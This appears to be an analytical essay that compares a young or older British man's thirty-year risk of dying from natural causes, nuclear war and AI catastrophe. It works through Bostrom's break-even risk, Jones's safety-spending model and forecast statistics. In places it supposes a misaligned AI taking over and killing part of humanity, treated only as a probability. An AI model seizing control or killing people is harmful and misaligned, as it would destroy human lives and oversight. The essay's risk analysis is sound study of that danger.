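These are lifetime probabilities, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the thirty-year 3.7%. The 35% also reflects the writer's pessimism about AI safety. A second version tripled the time until AGI and assumed a 15% chance of death if AGI had come in 2023, falling to 1% by 2060. In that version, the chance of dying from AGI is only 1% to 4% for most age groups.

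The model doesn't estimate life-years, but an illustration shows how much they depend on the counterfactual. If anyone who sees ageing solved lives another 1,000 years, the writer's life expectancy is more than 400 years with the first set of probabilities, compared with about 55 if nobody ever builds AGI. If AGI were certain to be safe, life expectancy would be about 275 years higher than with the first set.

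The danger from AGI reduces the writer's expected life-years by about 275 compared with safe AGI, but building AGI adds nearly 400 compared with never building it. Both figures come from the same probabilities. The 275 years measure the value of making AI safe, while the gain of nearly 400 is relevant to whether to build it at all.

The 2023 post warns against treating the results as a reason to hurry. Faster development would save some people from dying before AGI arrives, but under the model's assumptions it would also leave less time for safety work and so kill others. The writer thought safety work and healthy living were better choices, even for most purely selfish people.

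A commenter called the five-year estimate for solving ageing "an extremely wild claim". Researchers have barely managed to slow ageing in some parts of the body, and experiments on human ageing have to wait for people to age. These are good reasons to doubt the five-year estimate. The 80% figure is also poorly supported, since the writer chose it "without much thinking". The writer guessed that 60% of people with the option of a very long life would take it, which gives someone born around 1990 about a 24% chance of living to 1,000.

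### How a 97% risk can break even

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk from AI would be worth accepting for a longer life. He considers only people already alive and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live another 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age of the world's population. With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

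If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even value of x is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 certain years, if every year counts equally.

This 97% is the chance of dying, not the chance of an AI takeover. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of people who die, and that a misaligned AI might spare many people. If a takeover killed half of humanity, as Redwood Research estimates, x would be only 50% even if a takeover were certain. That would be far below the threshold, provided that the survivors still had their 1,400 years. This assumption is doubtful, because the AI would have just killed half of humanity.

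The threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left rather than 40, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Discounting has a similar effect. Some people value a year of life less the further away it is, even if they were certain to live to see it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today. With a constant hazard m and discount rate ρ, remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. At 3%, the 40 years shrink to 18.2 and the 1,400 to 32.6, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

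Bostrom models the 40 remaining years with a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, so discounting reduces them too much for a young person. A British man of 23 will probably live through most of the next fifty years, and his actual life table gives 26.6 discounted years rather than 18.2. His break-even risk is then only 18%.

| Case | Value of life without superintelligence, in years | Value if the launch succeeds | Break-even risk |
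|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, 1,400 years | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Average person, 20 extra years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Average person, 1,400 years, 3% discount | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| Average person, 20 extra years, 3% discount | 18.2 | 21.4 | 15% |
| British man of 23, 1,400 years, 3% discount | 26.6 | 32.6 | 18% |
| British man of 23, years after 70 worth nothing | 44.6 | 47 | 5% |

The last row uses what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living much beyond about 70 adds little to a life. A young man then has very little to gain, because he will probably reach 70 anyway. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less valuable today because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

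If superintelligence doubled the quality of life, the 44% threshold would rise to 72%. But most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so Bostrom also tries a model in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. With his central value for this effect and no change in quality of life, the threshold falls from 44% to 35%.

### How long to wait

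People could also launch superintelligence later, when it might be safer. In Bostrom's model of when to launch, each year of waiting reduces the risk that the launch kills everyone, but some people die of other causes before they can benefit.

If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, life expectancy is highest with a delay of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. With a 3% discount rate, the best delay is 11.3 years. Without progress on safety, waiting is useless, and an immediate launch is best in the undiscounted model even at a risk of 95%.

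The constant death rate matters even more here than it did for discounting. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people would die during a ten-year delay. The actual world death rate is about 0.75% a year, so about 7% would die, or somewhat more because those people would be ageing. The model therefore exaggerates the average person's loss from a short delay.

Replacing the constant rate with the life table lengthens the best delay for a British man of 23 from 9.4 years to about 27, by which time the risk would be down to 3%. His best delay is longer because he is very unlikely to die in his twenties or thirties. For a man of 65, the best delay is eight or nine years, close to the result for the supposedly average person.

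Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ in this way, and says the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also divides the delay into the time before AGI is possible and a pause afterwards, when researchers could test the actual system. He expects safety to improve fastest early in that pause. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely, though he warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse.

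### Objections to Bostrom's comparison

In the forum comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that AI might do something worse than kill people, such as help a powerful few keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting life-years would make that future look excellent if the victims lived for centuries. Bostrom's formula can give future life a low value, but he considers only positive values, so no outcome in his model is worse than death.

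Another reader proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It too offers a small chance of a very long life, but without the danger of killing everyone. Bostrom answered that few people sign up, although existing methods might already preserve people well enough. He agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to delay AI.

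Bostrom models a fall in death rates before superintelligence is launched, but he does not estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap in the calculation. If ordinary medicine alone could add 20 years, and superintelligence could add no more than that, the acceptable risk would fall from 33% to zero.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that the model counts only people now alive and reduces their interests to the length and quality of their own lives. Many people also care about what happens after they die. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

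Häggström offers no survey to support this guess. But people who already face a 5% chance of dying within thirty years may well object to someone else adding another 1%, so he has a strong point about consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

In the comments on the forum version, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that a count of life-years leaves out people's preferences for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, while concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. He granted that the paper does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, and said he was not defending its narrow viewpoint as the right one overall.

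Another commenter, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. He also thought that the paper often leaves out the qualification that its conclusions hold only if nobody but the living matters. For example, it calls surgery for a fatal condition "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without that qualification.

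The commenters disagreed about how much people care about humanity's future, which is partly an empirical question. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Habryka pointed to rules on nuclear waste and climate change that look decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens and leave large debts to future ones.

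A comparison of dangers to one living person can leave out future generations, but using the result to decide what humanity should do without considering them is a mistake. The formula for life expectancy does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Very few people would accept the second, and the first would very likely end humanity. Bostrom says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

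### What the living might pay to avoid the risk

The same concern for people now alive can also justify spending heavily on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next ten or twenty years, this comes to 5% to 10% of income a year.

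Those figures would be the right amount to spend only if the money removed the risk completely. To allow for doubt about that, Jones multiplies three numbers:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The share of national income worth spending on safety is approximately the product of three numbers. The first is how responsive the risk is to spending, measured as the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending (0.01%). The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000).

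In the central case of Jones's full model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income. This case assumes that spending could eliminate half of the risk and that spending a full year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. Nobody knows whether safety spending is close to that effective. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the average is above 8%, but the best amount is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

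For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim this was the right amount.

These results put no value on future generations. By contrast, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts life-years for the whole human species on a scale of a million years, and in its main model a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Its totals therefore cannot be compared with the one or two years at stake for a single person.

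Jones accounts for how many years a person has left. He treats the $10 million as the value for a 40-year-old with 40 more years to live, and reduces it to $7.5 million if the danger comes ten years later. Both figures work out to $250,000 per year of life. At that rate, the 1.5 years that the 23-year-old British man loses to AI would be worth nearly $400,000, and the 2.4 years from Jack_S's estimate of nuclear risk would be worth about $600,000.

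## How much the ranking changes with the inputs

The life-year totals used one estimate each for the nuclear and AI risks. With other published estimates, any of the three causes can rank first for a British man of 23. Comparing his chances of dying from each cause within thirty years, as if each risk acted alone, is enough to show when the ranking changes.

### Five estimates of the AI risk

Forecasts of AI extinction have different deadlines and conditions, so they need converting to the thirty years from 2026 to 2056. Hadshar's summary of the 2022 forecasting tournament, written with its organisers, gives the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI as 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. A straight line between them gives about 0.07% by 2056.

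After the tournament, the participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 6%. The question did not require AI to be the cause, but Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of AI risk. Using these estimates here also requires a probability that AGI arrives within the thirty years. The 2026 expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute implies about 48% by 2056.

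| Estimate | Calculation | AI risk over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022 | Between the medians for 2050 and 2100 | 0.07% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, assuming AGI | 1% × 48% | 0.5% |
| Experts in 2022, assuming AGI | 6% × 48% | 2.9% |
| The 2022 calculation | 7.9% × 47% | 3.7% |
| Its author's own guess about the danger | 25% × 48% | 12% |

The superforecasters' two answers differ by a factor of seven, partly because the 1% includes extinctions as late as 2100. The 0.5% is therefore probably a little high for thirty years. The 12% could be too low for someone who accepts the 25%, since a 90% chance of AGI by 2056, as the Metaculus forecasts suggest, would raise the 12% to 22.5%.

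### A man of 23

The next table combines four annual probabilities of nuclear war with three casualty fractions for Britain. It compares each result with the man's natural mortality of 5.2% and with the AI estimates above.

| Annual chance of war | Share of Britons killed | Nuclear risk, and break-even AI risk | Ranks first if the AI risk is 3.7% or less | Ranks first if the AI risk is 12% | Break-even danger of AGI |
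|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.07% | Natural | AI | 0.16% |
| 0.05% | 20% | 0.30% | Natural | AI | 0.62% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 0.75% | Natural | AI | 1.6% |
| 0.24% | 5% | 0.36% | Natural | AI | 0.75% |
| 0.24% | 20% | 1.4% | Natural | AI | 3.0% |
| 0.24% | 50% | 3.5% | Natural | AI | 7.4% |
| 0.38% | 5% | 0.57% | Natural | AI | 1.2% |
| 0.38% | 20% | 2.3% | Natural | AI | 4.7% |
| 0.38% | 50% | 5.5% | Nuclear war | AI | 12% |
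| 1.1% | 5% | 1.6% | Natural | AI | 3.4% |
| 1.1% | 20% | 6.4% | Nuclear war | AI | 13% |
| 1.1% | 50% | 15.2% | Nuclear war | Nuclear war | 32% |

The third column gives both the thirty-year risk from nuclear war and the AI risk that would equal it. The last column divides that risk by 48% to show how likely AGI would have to be to kill everyone, if it arrives, for AI to be as dangerous as the war. For example, if a war has a 0.24% annual probability and kills a fifth of Britons, AI is the larger danger for anyone who thinks AGI has more than a 3% chance of killing everyone. For AI to outrank natural mortality, that chance would have to exceed 11%.

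A British woman of 23 has a natural mortality of only 3.0%. For her, an AI risk of 3.7% ranks first in every row except three, where nuclear war ranks first.

Counting life-years instead of deaths lowers the risk at which either catastrophe matches natural mortality for the man, from 5.2% to about 4.6% if the risk is spread evenly. No estimate in the table lies between these two figures, so none of the rankings changes.

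Some combinations in the table are more plausible than others. The 1.1% annual probability includes wars with a single bomb, so it should be paired with a low casualty fraction. The 0.05% and 0.24% probabilities cover only wars with more than ten million deaths, so they should be paired with higher fractions. Pairing 1.1% with 5%, 0.38% with 20%, 0.24% with 20% or 50%, and 0.05% with 50% gives nuclear risks between 0.75% and 3.5%, compared with 0.07% to 15.2% across the whole table.

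Nuclear war ranks below natural mortality in all five of these better-matched pairs. Their break-even values for AGI range from 1.6% to 7.4%. With the superforecasters' 1% estimate from the 2022 tournament, nuclear war ranks above AI in all five pairs, but with the experts' 6%, AI ranks above nuclear war in four of them.

### A man of 65

Natural mortality over thirty years is 92.6% for a British man of 65, and it comes first whatever the other inputs are.

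| Annual chance of war | 5% of Britons killed | 20% killed | 50% killed | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.47% | Natural |
| 0.24% | 0.22% | 0.90% | 2.2% | Natural |
| 0.38% | 0.36% | 1.4% | 3.5% | Natural |
| 1.1% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 9.7% | Natural |

These figures account for the chance that he dies of something else before the war, which lowers the nuclear risk by more than a third. It also lowers an evenly spread AI risk from 12% to 7.6%. Even if AGI had a 48% chance of arriving and were certain to kill everyone, he would still be more likely to die of natural causes.

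His age doesn't affect the comparison between AI and nuclear war if both risks are spread evenly over the thirty years, because ordinary deaths reduce both in the same proportion. The break-even values in the earlier table therefore apply to him too, but they change if AGI arrives at one particular time. If a war has a 0.38% annual probability and kills half of Britons, an AI catastrophe five years from now would need a probability of about 4% to be as dangerous to him as the war. One twenty-five years from now would need about 14%, because he would probably have died by then.

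### The input that decides the order

Each catastrophe risk is roughly a product of its inputs, so the same percentage error in any input causes about the same percentage error in the result. Raising the annual probability of war from 0.24% to 0.48% has nearly the same effect as raising the casualty fraction from 20% to 40%. Adding five percentage points to the casualty fraction roughly doubles the result if the fraction was 5%, but raises it by only about a tenth if it was 50%.

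| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mortality of a British man of 23 | 3.6% | 5.2% | 1.4 |
| Chance of AGI by 2056 | 48% | 90% | 1.9 |
| Share of people an AI takeover kills | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Share of Britons a nuclear war kills | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Annual chance of nuclear war | 0.05% | 1.1% | 22 |
| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 1% | 25% | 25 |

The two nuclear inputs have wide ranges, but their errors partly cancel because a looser definition of nuclear war raises its probability and lowers the average death toll. Looser definitions of AGI have a similar but weaker effect. The chance that AGI arrives within thirty years affects the ranking less than the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, because the first is 48% and can only about double, while the second could be as low as a small fraction of 1%.

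There is little evidence to narrow that last input. Since nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, the 2022 tournament rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports that the experts who did this best gave AI a 0.24% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the experts. But the best-scoring group contained only five people, and their skill at predicting other forecasters' answers doesn't show that they can predict extinction.

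The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions it examines, all of which had an answer by mid-2025. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't settle which group's forecasts are more reliable either.

More research may not resolve forecasters' disagreement for some time. In a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried and sceptical forecasters' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

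### Means and medians

Most of the forecasts in the tables are medians. When an estimate is uncertain by a large factor, its mean can be several times higher than its median, and the choice between them can change the ranking.

The mean can be much higher than the median, as in the 2013 estimate of the probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post fitted a curve to the estimate's 90% interval, 0.02% to 7% a year, and got a mean of about 1.7%, compared with the median of about 0.4%.

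The commenter's figures are easy to check if the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, the usual choice for such a lopsided interval. The median is then the geometric midpoint, √(0.02% × 7%), or 0.37%. The spread of the curve, σ, is the natural logarithm of 7/0.02 divided by 3.29, which is 1.78. The mean is

0.37% × e^(σ²/2) = 1.8%

The commenter used Guesstimate, a tool that works by random sampling, which probably explains the small difference from 1.7%.

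Half of the candidate rates on this curve are below 0.37% a year, but some are much higher. The top 5%, all above 7% a year, account for more than half of the mean. Rates that high are hard to believe, because at 7% a year the chance of sixty years without such a war would be only about 1%. The mean of a skewed curve often depends on its least plausible values, which are worth checking before using the mean.

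If a probability distribution for the annual rate of nuclear war is believable, its mean is the right figure for the chance of war next year. For example, if the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the chance is 1%.

Estimates of AI extinction are even more skewed. Leaving out a few forecasts of exactly zero, the median annual risk through 2100 in the 2022 tournament data was 0.013% and the mean was 0.12%. Over thirty years these come to about 0.4% and 3.5%, so giving every forecaster equal weight means using a figure about nine times the median. But the highest forecast, 3.2% a year, accounts for about a sixth of that mean.

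### When the annual rate is uncertain

Uncertainty about a constant rate also has an opposite effect over long periods, making the cumulative chance of an event lower than the average rate would imply. Suppose the annual chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.2% or 2%, an average of 1.1%. A constant 1.1% would give a 28.2% chance of war within thirty years. But the lower rate gives 5.8% and the higher one 45.5%, which average 25.6%.

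The total is lower because, at a high rate such as 2%, a war will often have happened by the twentieth year, and the remaining years then add nothing to the chance of at least one war. For somebody living through the period, each peaceful year is evidence for the lower rate. After twenty peaceful years, the chance that the true rate is 2% falls from 50% to 41%, and the expected rate falls from 1.1% to 0.94%.

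The effect is much larger for the lopsided curve fitted to the 2013 estimate. A constant rate of 1.7% a year, the commenter's mean, gives a 40% chance of war within thirty years, and a constant rate of 0.4%, the median, gives 11%. Averaging the thirty-year chance over the whole curve gives about 22%, the same as a constant rate of 0.84% a year, which is about half the mean.

Suppose a reader of the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues considers three forecasts for 2045 equally likely: the experts' median of 5%, and the ends of their middle half, 1% and 18.5%. The median alone gives a 7.1% chance of war over thirty years. The correct way to combine the three forecasts is to average their thirty-year chances, which gives 11.3%. Averaging their annual rates instead gives 11.9%.

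If such a war killed half of Britons, the man's risk would therefore be 5.6% rather than the 3.5% in the table, and nuclear war would overtake natural mortality. Using the median instead of the mean was a much larger error here than ignoring uncertainty about the rate. (For wars anywhere in the world, 50% is still too high.)

### Multiplying uncertain steps

For AI, much of the spread comes from multiplying several uncertain probabilities. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a grant-making body called the Future Fund, draws on a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. They gave a probability for each of six steps to a catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives

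97.2% × 72.8% × 62.5% × 85.1% × 57.0% × 87.2% = 18.7%

The essay then accounts for how much the answers varied. A computer picked a random person's answer for each of the six steps separately and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The essay presents the geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk.

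When six probabilities are multiplied, one very low answer is enough to make the result low, and there are six chances of picking one. High answers to the other steps can't offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% leaves the total at 1.3%, because multiplying by a probability can never raise it.

The mechanism is real, but the probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary mean of the results, not 1.6%. That mean should still be about 18.7%, because the computer picks the six answers independently. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of a harmless illness and a 10% chance of one that is certain to kill him. His chance of dying is 10%, but the geometric mean of 0% and 100% is zero, whatever their weights. The essay calls the average misleading because the actual world has either a high or a low risk, and it recommends research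 to find out which. That is good advice for a funder, but a person who doesn't know which kind of world this is still faces the average risk.

Jenner, commenting on the essay, objected that the result depends on modelling disaster as a chain of steps that must all happen. The same method would give a much higher risk for a model with many separate routes to disaster, and Jenner thought that answer would be just as unreliable.

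Suppose, for example, that half of the respondents answer 90% to every question and half answer 10%, so the geometric mean of their answers is 30%. If a catastrophe needs three steps, the essay's method gives a risk of 30% × 30% × 30%, or 2.7%. If survival instead needs three safeguards to work, the same answers give a 2.7% chance of survival and a 97.3% risk. Ordinary averages give risks of 12.5% and 87.5%, so the choice of model changes the result with either method, but changes it more with the geometric mean.

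Based on the survey, AI could have an even chance of being a minor danger and still have the highest expected death toll. In about half of the simulations, the danger is below 3%. With a 48% chance of AGI, that means a thirty-year risk below 1.4%, which ranks AI far below natural mortality for the man of 23. But the average danger of 18.7% gives a risk of 9.0%, which puts AI first.

The 9.0% figure also has problems, because it includes catastrophes after 2056 and treats permanent loss of control as death. If an AI takeover kills only half of humanity, as Redwood Research estimates, the figure falls to 4.5% and natural mortality ranks first again.

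### When one catastrophe causes or prevents another

Separate rows for AI and nuclear war can count the same death twice. Some teams in the 2022 tournament listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI could exterminate humanity, along with engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains. The nuclear war forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected would also include a war that AI started.

Overlap lowers the combined risk and can also change the order. In the row where nuclear war has a risk of 5.5%, adding an AI risk of 3.7% gives 9.2%. If a quarter of the AI deaths would come from nuclear weapons, and the nuclear estimate already includes them, about 0.9 percentage points are counted twice and the combined risk is 8.3%. Assigning the shared deaths to AI reduces the nuclear figure to 4.6%, below natural mortality. Assigning them to nuclear war reduces the AI figure to 2.8%. The man's combined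 risk is the same either way.

The tournament offers weak evidence that the overlap in people's estimates is small. The superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for diseases and 0.05% for natural disasters. These add up to about 8%, and their median on a separate question about all causes combined was 9.05%. A large overlap would make the total smaller than the sum. The evidence is weak because medians from separate questions need not add up, and the total may include causes that had no question of their own.

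Experts disagree about whether the causes can be separated. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes of this size from AI and from any cause. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median forecasts for this century were 10% from AI and 15% from all causes, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the danger to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the dangers from other causes were substantial on their own.

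These medians also suggest that the experts expect the other risks to stay roughly the same however fast AI progresses. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15% and the AI risk is 10%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These are rough estimates, because medians can't be strictly subtracted or divided in this way.

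A nuclear war could also reduce the AI risk by destroying chip factories, data centres and the economies that pay for them, but only if it came first, which limits the effect. If the annual chance of war is 0.38%, the AI risk is spread evenly over the period, and any such war delays AGI until after 2056, the chance of war removes an average of 5.5% of the AI risk, lowering it from 3.7% to 3.5%. If the annual chance of war is 1.1%, the AI risk falls to 3.1%. Regional wars would probably delay AI by less.

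### Speculative numbers beside counted deaths

Some readers of the 2022 calculation objected to the comparison itself. One argued that putting natural deaths and AI deaths on the same chart made the two figures look equally trustworthy, although the first came from records of people who had died and the second was a prediction of something that had never happened.

The author replied that the medical numbers are also predictions. They are calculated by assuming that a man of 23 will face today's death rates for thirty years, with no medical breakthroughs, severe pandemics or major wars. He agreed that they were more reliable than the AI numbers, but thought the difference was one of degree. Both columns are estimates of the chance that the same man dies by the same date, so he thought it reasonable to compare them. He added that governments should be able to weigh the danger of nuclear war,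 however uncertain the estimate, against ordinary dangers to their citizens.

A critic then asked for error bounds. If the AI risk could be ten times higher or lower, AI's share of early deaths could be anywhere from 6% to 87%. (The critic first wrote 0.6%, and the author corrected the arithmetic.) The critic called a tenfold margin "insanely small" for something so speculative, and saw no justification, given that range, for calling AI anyone's most likely cause of early death.

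The author doubted that a probability range such as 0.5% to 50% means anything, because a single probability such as 5% already expresses uncertainty. He also thought that error bounds around invented numbers could make them look scientific and so create false confidence. The critic answered that a wide range at least shows readers how little anyone knows.

The critic is right that a range can have a useful meaning. It can show how far an estimate might move after more research, or how widely informed people disagree. The author was open to the first meaning. If two people both put a risk at 5%, one after counting thousands of cases and the other by guessing, only the guesser should expect to change the number much.

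But the critic also called it "weird" to say that a wildly speculative event is more likely than a well-studied one, and asked for a counterexample. One is a government losing power within the next twenty years. Nobody can calculate the chance of this for a particular government, but in most democracies it is plainly higher than the 1 in 36 chance of throwing two sixes. A vague probability can be compared with a precise one when its whole plausible range lies above or below the precise one, but the plausible range for AI extends to both sides of the figure for natural mortality.

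Using the critic's range also raises the expected AI risk. If 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% are equally likely, their mean is 13.7%, well above the 5.3% for natural mortality. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to rank AI lower.

A bias in one direction would be a better reason to doubt the comparison than uncertainty alone. The author defended the comparison on the condition that the uncertain number was as likely to be too low as too high, but he had also warned of an upward bias in the AI estimates. AI's lead over any single natural cause, 3.7% against at most 1.3%, disappears if that bias has tripled the AI estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'.
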